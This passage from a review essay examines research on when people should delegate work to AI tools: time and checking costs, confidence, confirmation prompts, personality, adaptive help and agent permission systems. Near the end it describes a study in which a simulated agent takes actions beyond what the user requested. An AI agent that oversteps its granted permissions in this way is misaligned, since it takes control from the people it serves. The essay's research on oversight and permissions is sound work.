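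Surprisingly, estimating the times did not help more. One possible reason is that people used the right method but misremembered the times. Software could fix this by recording how long a user takes with and without the tool. Qiao and colleagues recommend collecting such data, and suggest using progress bars and similar designs to change how long a wait feels. Showing people their own times seems more honest, and they could use the information elsewhere.

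Their other suggestion is to let the tool work in the background. In the experiment, anyone who clicked away from the page got a warning and an alert sound, so the wait was wasted time. If the user can do something else useful, most of *W* disappears. In the invented example, using the tool would then be worthwhile however long it took, unless the user needed the result soon.

People misjudge tools in their real work too. In the trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), AI slowed programmers by 19%, though they had forecast that it would make them 24% faster. METR still considers programmers' own estimates of the speedup unreliable, even with later tools.

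Experience might correct these beliefs only slowly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people were more likely to hand over a decision when they thought the AI was accurate. When they got new evidence about its accuracy, they adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have.

### Confidence in oneself and in the tool

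The Autodesk participants knew the tool's error rate, but users of generative AI usually have to guess both how often the tool is wrong and how well they would do alone. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, looked at how users' confidence in the tool and in themselves affects whether they use it.

Participants planned four imaginary events: a staff retreat, an open house for job candidates, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before and after each one, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7. The AI's advice was the same for everyone, a GPT-4 plan from which the researchers had secretly removed important steps. In the first study, for example, the camping plan left out transport and the dinner plan left out the invitations. The participant with the most complete plan for each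 event won $10.

In Study 1, 200 people could ask for the advice, and did so 81% of the time. They were more likely to ask if they were confident in the AI, and less likely if they were confident in themselves. Both kinds of confidence also affected how closely they followed the advice. In Study 2, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to get advice on two of the events or on none.

| | Study 1: asked for advice | Study 1: declined it | Study 2: given advice | Study 2: given none |
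| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps of a model plan covered | 55.0% | 27.4% | 55.5% | 43.5% |
| Removed steps included | 15.2% | 30.5% | 17.9% | 24.7% |

The advice made plans more complete, but people who had it were less likely to think of what was missing. Study 2 used random assignment, so this was not just because careless people ask for advice. However, GPT-4 also scored the plans and may have favoured plans like its own.

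It is sensible to decide by comparing confidence in the tool, which is roughly an estimate of *p*, with confidence in oneself, which is an estimate of how the job would go by hand. But the comparison is only as reliable as those estimates. In Study 1, neither kind of confidence predicted whether people would include the missing step, although in Study 2 self-confident people included it slightly more often. People who declined advice in Study 1 also covered far fewer steps than the people in Study 2 who had no choice. This comparison is rough because the samples are separate, but it suggests that many of those who declined were not especially good planners or did not try very hard.

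Getting advice raised people's confidence in the AI, even though the advice had gaps. Colombatto and colleagues also conclude that it raised people's confidence in themselves. This is doubtful, because average self-confidence after the task was the same with and without advice (*p* = 0.999 for the difference). Instead, people's ratings after the task depended a little less on their ratings before it. Neither effect carried over to the next event that people planned alone.

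### When errors are hard to see

A wrong square in the painting task was easy to spot because the number printed on it was in a different colour, but nothing in a camping plan shows that the transport is missing. When errors are hard to see, the user has to spend time checking and will still miss some.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, extends the rule to cover this. In a simplified version, *C* is the time spent writing the request and checking the result, *d* is the share of errors the user catches, and *L* is the later cost of an error that slips through:

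*W* + *C* + *p* × [*d* × *R* + (1 − *d*) × *L*] < *M*

In the invented example, suppose that *C* is 15 seconds and the user catches 80% of the errors. The request, the check and the expected repairs then take 39 of the 60 seconds. The user misses an error in 6% of jobs, so even with no wait, the tool is no longer worth using if each missed error loses the user more than 350 seconds (just under six minutes).

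A user who skips the check will look faster, because the measured time leaves out the time spent fixing mistakes later. Lijo applies this to an earlier experiment with management consultants, who got a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. With GPT-4 and some guidance on using it, they took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 24.5 more mistakes per hundred tasks, so the AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix (11.5 ÷ 0.245). A current model might well get that task right, but the same calculation applies to whatever it still gets wrong.

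When the work is long, checking it can take up most of the time. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI collected professional tasks that took experts an average of 404 minutes. GPT-5 did them about 90 times faster, but an expert needed 109 minutes to review each result, and reviewers preferred GPT-5's work to a human expert's only 39% of the time. If the expert reviewed everything and redid the other 61% from scratch, each task would take about 360 minutes on average, only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since many of the results that lost were still usable, and newer models should need fewer repairs. But as Lijo points out, even if every result were perfect, reviewing them would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times.

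Users could skip the review if they knew the tool was reliable enough, but learning this takes a lot of checking. By Lijo's method, a user must check about 300 results in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

### When the task matters to the user

The rule counts time spent working by hand only as a loss. Some of the Autodesk participants enjoyed the painting, and one called it "therapeutic". They had agreed to work as fast as possible, so by that standard they chose badly, but someone who paints for pleasure loses nothing by not using the tool. Nor does a student who takes lecture notes by hand to learn.

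People who care about the result also have more reason to check it, and may know more about what it should contain. The host of a real dinner party would probably remember to invite the guests. Colombatto's participants were planning imaginary events, so they may have missed more than they would have when planning real ones.

Higher stakes make *L* larger, so people should delegate less or check more. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that people delegated less when the stakes were higher. In the study, 73 students did sixteen small jobs on a website, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group worked by hand, another could also use an AI assistant, and a third group was told to use the assistant as much as possible. The students with an assistant used it as much for deleting things as for safer jobs. But the records were not their own,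 so a wrong deletion had no consequences for them. The researchers also counted only messages to the assistant, which would not show whether students checked deletions more carefully.

The assistant did not save a significant amount of time. The group that worked by hand averaged 48 seconds per job, and the group told to rely on the assistant averaged 47. But the second group clicked only about 6 times per job, compared with 10 for the first. Someone who mainly wants to save effort may find a tool worth using even if it is no faster.

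About half the variation in how much students used the assistant came from differences between the students. Even in the group told to rely on it, some used it for many of the jobs and others hardly at all.

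## Which users want to confirm and which want automatic action

If how much people delegate varied with their age or personality, designers could choose a suitable starting level of automation for each user. In *Balancing automation and control*, Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026) looked for effects of age and gender in an experiment that varied only whether a travel assistant asked before acting.

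### An assistant that asks and one that acts

The participants were employed adults in Germany. Each played Anna Schneider, an employee who needed approval for a business trip from Hamburg to Munich, and gave the trip details to a German-language chatbot. One version of the chatbot filed the request as soon as it had enough information. The other listed the details and waited for the user to confirm them. The two versions correspond roughly to steps 7 and 5, respectively, on the ten-step scale.

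The paper's abstract lists 451 participants aged 18 to 65, but the analysis covers 462 people aged 19 to 78. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to the automatic version and 229 to the version that asked for confirmation. Afterwards, everyone rated how much they agreed with several statements on each of five topics.

| Rating | Example of a statement | Effect of asking (p) | Effect of age (p) | Did age change the effect of asking? (p) |
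| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | "I trust this chatbot" | 1.000 | 0.440 | 1.000 |
| Autonomy | "I could control how the tasks were done" | 1.000 | 0.236 | 0.409 |
| Transparency | "The chatbot makes its reasoning process clear to me" | 0.213 | 0.005 | 1.000 |
| Ease of use | "I would find the chatbot easy to use" | 1.000 | 0.440 | 0.337 |
| Usefulness | "I would find the chatbot useful in my job" | 1.000 | < 0.001 | 1.000 |

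(The p-values are adjusted for the number of tests, which pushes many of them up to 1.)

Asking for confirmation had no significant effect on any of the five ratings individually, but it did when Hennekeuser and colleagues tested all five together (p = 0.047). A combined test can detect a pattern that no single rating shows, such as slightly more transparency along with slightly less ease of use. But the effect accounted for only about 2% of the variation, and the p-value was barely under 0.05 after the researchers had removed 20 people with unusual ratings. The published tables give no average ratings for the two versions, so they do not show which one people liked better.

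Surprisingly, people who could confirm the request did not feel more in control. One likely reason is that the trip was fixed in advance, so Anna had little to decide. Each participant also used only one version, so they could not compare the two. Those who could confirm were asked only once, and an agent that asks twenty times in an afternoon might get very different ratings.

All of these results are about perceptions. The researchers planted no errors and did not report whether confirming helped anyone catch a wrong date or destination, which is the main reason to ask users for confirmation. If people do find the two versions about equally good to use, designers can choose the one that prevents more mistakes, but they cannot learn which one that is from this experiment.

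### Age

According to the abstract, age "played a critical role in shaping these responses". Younger people found the chatbot more transparent and more useful, whichever version they had. Men also found it more useful than women did.

The experiment found no significant difference in how older and younger people responded to a confirmation step, either on the separate ratings or on all five together (p = 0.159). The paper calls the combined result significant at one point and elsewhere reports that younger people found the chatbot easier to use, but its tables support neither claim.

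A modest age difference could still exist, since detecting one takes a much larger sample than detecting an overall effect. Age might also partly reflect experience with chatbots, which the researchers did not measure. Their results don't support their suggestion that software could infer a user's age and adjust how often it asks for confirmation. Doing so would also treat experienced older users, such as a 70-year-old programmer, as novices.

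### Measuring need for cognition

Personality might be a better guide than age. People with a high need for cognition, the tendency to seek and enjoy effortful thinking, might read a plan carefully before approving it, while those with a low need might only glance at it.

Researchers measure need for cognition with a questionnaire. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) used a six-item version, in which people rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. One statement is "I would prefer complex to simple problems". Another, "Thinking is not my idea of fun", is scored in reverse, so a 1 counts as a 5. The total runs from 6 to 30.

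Like many researchers, they then split people into a high and a low group at the median. This makes the results easy to report but discards information. If the median is 21, people who score 22 and 30 both count as high, while someone who scores 20 counts as low. The median also depends on the sample, so the same person could count as high in one study and low in another.

### Does it change decisions made with AI?

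Cau and Spano asked 288 people, most with little experience of lending, to accept or reject eight loan applications. Some had no help. Others saw an AI's recommendation and its confidence score, and most of them also saw one of four kinds of explanation. The AI was wrong about three of the eight applications.

Among people who saw explanations, the high and low groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.78) or in how hard they found the task (p = 0.47). Both groups relied most on the applicant's details, then on the explanation, and least on the AI's recommendation and scores. The AI's displayed confidence mattered far more, and a high score multiplied the odds that people would follow the recommendation by about 3.4.

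An earlier experiment is often cited as evidence that the trait does matter. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrate for a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to identify the right ingredient to replace.

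Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had a cognitive forcing function, a design meant to make people think before they accept an answer. They had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. The table shows how participants did when the AI was wrong.

| Correct when the AI was wrong | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing function |
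| --- | --- | --- |
| Ingredient to remove, high need for cognition | 8% | 29% |
| Ingredient to remove, low need for cognition | 9% | 26% |
| Best complete swap, high need for cognition | 2% | 11% |
| Best complete swap, low need for cognition | 3% | 6% |

The forcing designs helped on meals where the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did better on them, finding the right ingredient 49% of the time. Across all the meals, the forcing designs made no significant difference.

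Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people high in need for cognition benefited more. This rests mainly on the complete swaps, where the high group improved significantly, by about 9 percentage points, while the low group's improvement of 3 points was not significant. These figures are uncertain enough that the gap between the groups could be due to chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient to remove.

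People who enjoy thinking were more likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions when they saw them immediately. They chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 77% of the time, compared with 50% for people who enjoy thinking less, who more often made a different mistake of their own.

The two experiments do not directly contradict each other, because Cau and Spano always showed the advice immediately and used no forcing designs. They cite two studies of music recommendations with the same pattern, in which need for cognition made a difference when users had to open the explanations themselves, but not when the explanations were always visible. They also suggest that their loan task may have been too complex and unfamiliar for the trait to matter. But they cite more recent experiments, some with forcing designs, in which need for cognition did not reliably predict accuracy or reliance on AI either.

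The evidence from generative AI is similarly weak. In the main experiment of *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Need for cognition was only marginally associated with judging the plans and drafts correctly.

### Liking a design and benefiting from it

None of these experiments tested whether people with a high need for cognition want approval prompts. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, however, this group liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the designs that showed the suggestion at once. People with a low need for cognition had no clear preference. Given a settings menu, some of the people who benefit most clearly from forcing might therefore turn it off. Participants overall did best on the meals the AI got wrong when they used the designs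 they liked and trusted least.

The experiment with AI-written plans found a mismatch similar to the one the lecture experiment found with finished notes. Some people had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, and others had to imagine what would happen if an important step failed or changed. People found the "what if" questions more helpful, but those who got them accepted more faulty work than those who looked for assumptions. This does not show that the assumption questions help, because they did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with no questions, and the people who got them went from the highest accuracy to the lowest when the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and people.

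### The Human Agency Scale

Other researchers have asked people about particular tasks instead of their personality. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Each worker rated only tasks they knew from their own job. The survey introduced the Human Agency Scale, where a higher number means more human involvement, the reverse of most automation scales.

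| Level | Who does the work |
| --- | --- |
| H1 | The AI agent does the task alone |
| H2 | The agent does best with a little human input |
| H3 | The person and the agent are equal partners, and do better together than either would alone |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to succeed |
| H5 | The agent cannot work without continuous human involvement |

H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5.

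Fifty-two AI experts rated the same tasks, based on what systems could do in early 2025. The experts and workers chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5%, which could cause friction as AI improves, according to the paper. They chose a lower level for the remaining quarter. These tasks get less attention in the paper, but they may be where people are most likely to hand over too much to AI.

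Shao and colleagues call the level workers chose "desired", but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who chose H4 might have enjoyed the task and wanted to keep it, or might have wanted to hand it over but doubted that an agent could do it well. Some of the gap between workers and experts could therefore be a disagreement about what AI can do, and it could shrink as workers see better agents. The experts also agreed only partly with one another, scoring 0.51 on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

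In a separate, more direct question, workers rated how much they would want an AI to do the whole task for them. The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks, but for only 17.1% of those in arts, design and media. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers were somewhat less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (correlation −0.28) or tasks where they worried about losing their job (−0.22).

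The results are averages for each task, so they show little about which workers want more control than their colleagues. They do suggest that the same worker might want an agent to compile a list on its own but to work with them on a difficult judgment.

A newer survey of 289 US adults who had used AI found similar differences outside work (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*). Each participant rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than physical or mental health. They also wanted more automation if they trusted the agent, had already used AI for that task or expected to save money, and less if they thought automation would make the activity less fulfilling. Many wanted the agent to do much of the work while they kept the final say. These are associations, so the survey cannot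 show whether using AI for a task makes people want more automation or wanting more automation leads them to use AI.

### Which differences to design for

Small studies can easily find differences between people without showing that those differences are stable. Meske and Ünal (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Control in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 24 people try five automation levels in a face-recognition task. Every level gave some people their best results and others their worst, and the researchers conclude that no single level suits everyone. But if the levels were equally good for everybody and each person's best level were pure luck, there would still be a 98% chance that every level came out best for at least one person. To show that people really differ, researchers would have to test them again and see whether each person's best level stayed the same.

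The findings on preference do not depend on which participants did well. In Meske and Ünal's study, each automation level had some participants who liked it and others who disliked it. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), most people who had played a negotiation game preferred an AI adviser to a coach or to an agent that acted for them. Trust and control was a common reason for choosing the adviser, but people who wanted no AI also gave this reason. It would therefore be hard to guess the right setting from someone's general attitude to control, and much simpler to let them choose.

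The evidence that preferences differ between tasks is strong enough to guide design. An assistant could start with more automation for booking travel than for medical decisions, and let users change the level for each kind of task. The evidence on age, gender and need for cognition is too weak to use this way. Designers would also have to collect or guess personal information to make predictions that might be no better than chance. Skill at the task is a more promising basis for setting the level, because people may need it to notice that something is wrong.

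Some users also have practical reasons to want more pauses. In a small study, ten blind and low-vision people tried *Morae* (2025), an agent that stops when the user has a choice to make, and all preferred it to two other agents. They still wanted to adjust the pauses. One was happy to let the agent continue alone but thought that others might want more stops because monitoring it was difficult. A sighted user can see at a glance that the agent has picked the wrong size or colour, but someone using a screen reader may not find out unless the agent stops.

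It is still unclear whether people choose the level of automation that helps them most. Researchers could ask people whether they want to confirm an agent's actions, then randomly assign them to confirmation or automatic action and plant some errors. If confirmation prevented more mistakes among people who had asked for it than among the others, their preference would be a useful guide to their needs. If it helped both groups equally, letting people turn it off would sacrifice some protection against mistakes for comfort, which may be reasonable for a restaurant booking but is harder to justify for a bank transfer.

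## Assistants that adjust their help to each user

Age and personality are poor guides to how much help someone needs from AI, but an assistant could monitor how the person is doing and adjust its help as they work. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, built an assistant like this for online questionnaires. People who fill these in alone can get stuck without anyone noticing, and in earlier studies often fewer than 10% of them used the optional explanations. A fixed rule, such as offering help after 30 seconds of inactivity, can be triggered by someone who is reading slowly but isn't in difficulty.

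The 32 participants each answered four blocks of 20 general-knowledge questions, such as how a turbocharger works. Every question had five options.

### Predicting when someone needs help

Two electrodes on the fingers measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly from stress or mental effort. The web page recorded how often the cursor reversed direction vertically, how often it rested for more than half a second, and how long these rests lasted in total. The assistant used this information as follows:

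1. In the first block, which served as calibration, participants rated the mental load of each question on a seven-point scale.
2. The system used the ratings to fit two formulas to the individual. One estimates mental load from the change in skin conductance since the question appeared, and the other estimates it from the mouse. Both also include whether the question is easy or hard, which the researchers knew from earlier test results.
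3. In the other three blocks, the system takes the higher of the two estimates. If it is above a threshold, which starts at 12, a message asks whether the person wants help.
4. A person who accepts selects a word, a phrase or the whole question, and a language model explains it in about a hundred words. The model was LLaMA-2-7B, a small one from 2023.
5. After each answer, the system raises or lowers the threshold.

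Taking the higher estimate lets one sensor make up for the other, but a loose electrode could then trigger an offer by itself.

The threshold changes according to whether the person got help and whether they answered correctly:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No offer of help | +1 | −4 |
| Offer accepted | −1 | −2 |
| Offer declined | +4 | +2 |

The assistant becomes more likely to offer help after it misses a chance to help, and less likely after it makes an unwanted offer. This is mostly sensible, but some of the rules are based more on what people seem to want than on what they need. People who decline help and then get the question wrong will get fewer offers, while people who always accept will get more and more, even for questions they could have answered alone. One participant said he would accept help even when completely sure, because he lost nothing by accepting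 it.

The rules also require an answer key, which opinion surveys don't have. An assistant that had the answer to a user's question could simply give it. Liu and colleagues suggest that surveys without a key could instead use signs of poor responses, such as skipped questions.

### What a lower threshold costs

No threshold avoids both missed needs and needless interruptions unless the estimates are perfect. Suppose a person answers ten questions. On the four where they need help, their estimated mental load is 16, 13, 11 and 9. On the six where they don't, it is 14, 11, 10, 9, 7 and 5. (All these figures are invented.)

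| Threshold | Offers of help | Missed needs | Needless interruptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

Lowering the threshold from 12 to 10 prevents one missed need and adds one interruption, so it is worthwhile if a miss does more harm than an interruption. Lowering it again to 8 prevents one more miss but adds two interruptions, so it is worthwhile only if a miss does more than twice as much harm as an interruption. Under the experiment's rules, a single wrong answer without help moves the threshold from 12 to 8.

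Liu and colleagues favour a low threshold for long tasks because someone who struggles with one question may have less energy for the next. This is plausible, but they report no analysis of how one question affected later answers.

### Matched, mismatched and random timing

Each participant tried three ways of changing the threshold, in random order, with one block of questions for each. The matched version used the rules above. The mismatched version reversed them, so a wrong answer without help made the next offer less likely. The random version changed the threshold by an arbitrary amount. The sensors, formulas and language model were the same in all three.

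| Average | Matched | Random | Mismatched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 62% | 55% | 51% |
| Missed needs | 21% | 43% | 44% |
| Offers of help in 20 questions | 14.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| Offers accepted | 9.8 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Acceptance rate | 68% | 44% | 39% |
| Belief that the system means well (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 3.41 | 3.08 |

The matched version did significantly better on every measure except the number of offers. Participants also rated it as more efficient and dependable, and felt they had put in less effort.

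The paper's main result is that accuracy rose from 41% to 62%. But the 41% was measured in the calibration block, before the assistant had offered any help, so most of the rise could come from getting help, whatever its timing. The difference between good and bad timing is 7 to 10 percentage points, or one to two questions out of 20. The abstract also reports that missed needs fell from 50.9% to 22.9%, a slightly larger drop than the per-participant averages in the table show.

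Even the smaller difference in accuracy may not be due to timing alone. People accepted three or four more explanations per block with the matched version, so they may have done better because they got more help. The matched version was not very selective, offering help on 70% of the questions. An assistant that offered help on every question would have missed no needs, but it would have interrupted people six more times per block.

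The two comparison versions were also easy to beat. Under the reversed rules, each question a person got wrong without help raised the threshold by four points, so someone who kept getting questions wrong might never be offered help. The number of offers did vary much more between people in the mismatched and random versions. A fixed threshold or a permanent help button would have been a harder test.

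The measure of missed needs relied on what people reported after trying each question. People who had just read an explanation may have been more likely to say they needed it, which would make the matched version look more accurate.

The experiment therefore supports sensible threshold rules over bad ones, but it does not show that the sensors were necessary. This matters because skin conductance data could reveal stress about a question on debt or illness, even if the person left the answer blank. Liu and colleagues expect future systems to get such data from smartwatches, which some survey panels have begun to try. Nobody should have to provide it if mouse movements would work nearly as well, and the paper does not report how well the assistant would have worked with mouse data alone.

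Adaptive help can also be hard to predict. In interviews, 30 of the 32 participants said the assistant had not disrupted their work, but half had noticed help arriving at odd times or failing to arrive. Some waited for an offer that never came. Another said of a block with plenty of help, "I was chilling because I knew the AI would help me anyway". People apparently adjusted their effort to what they expected the system to do, so an assistant that adapts to its user's effort may also change that effort.

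### Learning from recorded decisions

Liu and colleagues wrote their threshold rules by hand. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) instead had a computer work out the rules from records of what had helped people before. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions lead to the highest reward. "Offline" means that it learns from existing records and does not experiment on users while they work.

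Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for an imaginary person. Daniel, for example, is a 31-year-old cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible, so a set with pilates suits him better than one with running and rope skipping. The AI recommended the wrong set for about a quarter of the questions.

| Part of the method | In this experiment |
| --- | --- |
| State: what the system knows | The person's need for cognition (high or low), which of four topics the question turns on, whether the AI is right, how well the person has done on that topic, and how much they knew at the start |
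| Action: what it can do | Give no help, show an explanation, show a recommendation with an explanation, or provide a button that reveals both |
| Reward: what it tries to increase | Correct answers now, correct answers later without help, or a mixture |

The reward is *r* = (1 − *λ*)*p* + *λd*, where *p* is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and *d* is 1 if they later answer a question on the same topic correctly without help. Setting *λ* to 0 rewards only accuracy on the current question, and setting it to 1 rewards only learning.

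To collect the records, the researchers gave 142 people varied kinds of help, chosen largely at random, on 24 questions each. The program then estimated a value *Q* for each action in each state, using a method called Q-learning. For every recorded decision, it updated the estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The term in square brackets is the difference between what happened and the program's estimate. The learning rate *α* determines how far the estimate moves, and *γ* determines how much the value of the next state, *s*′, counts. When optimizing for accuracy, the researchers set *γ* to 0, so only the current answer mattered. If an explanation has a value of 0.50 in some state and *α* is 0.1, a correct answer raises the value to 0.55 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.45. After 200 passes through the records, the system's policy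 was to choose the action with the highest value in each state.

With 64 possible states and four actions, the 3,408 recorded decisions average only 13 examples per combination. Describing the user in more detail would require far more data.

### Accuracy is easier to improve than learning

Buçinca and colleagues tested the policies in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. In both, people gave significantly more correct answers under the policy that aimed at accuracy than when they were always shown a recommendation and an explanation. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition got 75% right with this policy, compared with 59% for people without AI and 71% for the AI alone. It is rare to outperform both, because people who work with an AI often do worse than the AI alone.

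The policy did this mainly by withholding advice when the AI was wrong. It could do so because the researchers included whether the AI was wrong in the policy's input (the state). A real system can only estimate its own reliability, and if it could identify its wrong answers with certainty, it could correct them. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. Their results show how much better people could do if the policy had perfect information about the AI's errors, so a real system would probably help less.

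The policy aimed at learning was less successful. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more, as measured by an unaided test, with this policy than with the one aimed at accuracy, but no more than when they always got a recommendation and an explanation. People high in need for cognition learned about as much with any of the policies. In the larger second experiment, average learning did not differ significantly between the policies for either group.

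One likely reason is that the system could choose from only four kinds of help, and perhaps none of them taught people much. The explanations gave facts about exercises, such as that pilates improves flexibility, but not how to weigh a person's goals against their preferences. The second experiment also had fewer practice questions than the first. A test at the end is also a much weaker signal than a right or wrong answer after every question, so a system that aims to improve both results could easily end up mostly improving the one that is easier to measure.

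### Agents that work out when to ask

In both of these systems, the person still does the task. An agent can adapt its automation level more directly by sometimes acting alone and sometimes stopping to ask. The office robot tested by Salikutluk and colleagues did this with handwritten rules, but newer systems calculate when a question is worthwhile or learn from users when to ask.

*Value of Information* (2026) proposes that an agent should ask a question when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden on the user. Suppose an agent is 80% sure which of two trains a traveller means, and undoing a wrong booking takes 20 minutes. A question saves an average of 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes, so the agent should ask if answering takes less than that. In tests on tasks such as medical diagnosis and online shopping, this method did better than simpler rules and did not need a new threshold for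 each task. But it needs an estimate of the burden on the user, which may be greater during a meeting than on a quiet afternoon.

Longer tasks are harder because errors accumulate. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, all ten steps of a task will be right only 35% of the time. A user who checks only at the end may have to search the whole record for the first mistake, then wait while the agent redoes everything after it. But checking every step may save little time over doing the job by hand. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculate where to place checks to minimize the expected total time, based on how reliable each step is and how long it takes to check, find and redo mistakes.

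In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that edited images, filled a shopping basket or played a cooking game. Checks at calculated times reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with one check at the end, and 39 people preferred them. The experiment did not compare them with evenly spaced checks, so a much simpler schedule might have worked as well. The calculation also assumes that users spot a mistake when they look for it. In a pilot study with real agents, people failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. The timings could vary from person to person, but the researchers left this for later work.

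In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) adapted a web agent to the user. They recorded 20 people using an agent for 400 tasks, such as finding a flight or a used car, and grouped them by four styles of intervening. Some intervened often, some made brief corrections and handed control back, some took over near the end, and some almost never intervened. The researchers then trained language models to predict, before each action, whether the user would step in, and built an agent that asked the user only when the models predicted an intervention.

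They report that training improved the accuracy of these predictions by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. But the better model predicted 85.3% of steps correctly, the same as always predicting that the user will do nothing. Accuracy is a poor measure here because people intervened at only about one step in seven. On a measure that gives credit only for finding the interventions, the model scored 0.30, where 1 is perfect. Always predicting an intervention scored 0.26, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training, scored 0.29.

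Sixteen people later gave the adapted agent ratings 36.8% higher than those for an earlier version. Only four of them had used both versions, and all four used the adapted one second. The higher ratings are encouraging, but they could partly reflect differences between the groups or familiarity with the task.

### When adapting to people works against them

Guo and colleagues trained their models to predict when users intervene, but users do not always intervene when they should. If a user overlooks a wrong date, the recording contains no intervention, which trains the model not to pause for the user in such cases. The researchers left the most hands-off users out of the training because they never intervened. An agent that followed these users' habits would never stop for them, although they may be the most likely to miss a mistake.

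Habits also change. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which interviewed and surveyed software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or busy they are. Someone who approves everything on a Friday evening may just be tired, so an agent that treats them as a hands-off user on Monday may be adapting to their fatigue rather than to a lasting preference.

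User ratings are also an unreliable guide for adjusting help. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 workers wrote essays with AI, and some got extra prompts to specify their goals and break the task into parts. Those with the prompts wrote better essays but found the AI less helpful and more demanding. A system that learned from ratings would probably have removed the prompts.

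A tutor can respond to what a learner does without simply giving them what they ask for. The programming tutor in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, by Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), starts by pointing out a decision the learner has to make, such as whether to add a surcharge before or after a discount. If the learner doesn't use this, the tutor gives a hint, then a contrasting example, and eventually the answer to that one decision. As soon as the learner uses the help, the tutor goes back to giving as little help as possible.

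Each of 131 adults tried the adaptive tutor, a tutor that only asked questions, and an ordinary assistant that did whatever they asked. The adaptive tutor was less frustrating than the question-only tutor. It gave away the full answer in one session in sixteen, compared with one in six for the question-only tutor, which was never supposed to do so. The study compared effort, frustration and delegation, so it doesn't show whether the learners became better programmers.

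A tutor that adapts well can help only if people keep using it. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off an AI tutor's restrictions when they had the option. Removing the option might not solve this, because students can usually open another chatbot.

### Who controls the adaptation

In Liu's interviews, 22 participants liked the assistant taking the initiative, while three wanted more control over when it appeared. The researchers suggest letting users switch between automatic help, a discreet signal that help is available, and help only on request. This would combine adaptive and adaptable automation, but they have not tested it.

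Control over the system's goal may matter more than control over its timing. An employer could set a decision aid to maximise today's accuracy when the employee would rather learn the job. Buçinca and colleagues argue that users should choose the system's goal and which personal information it may track. Otherwise, a company could use scores for skill or motivation to decide whom to promote or dismiss. Their own system needed such scores to work, so better adaptation could mean less privacy.

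Agents offer users limited control. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. An experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, suggests that letting people write their own rules to close these gaps can backfire.

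In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. An AI model reviewed the actions for a second group. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

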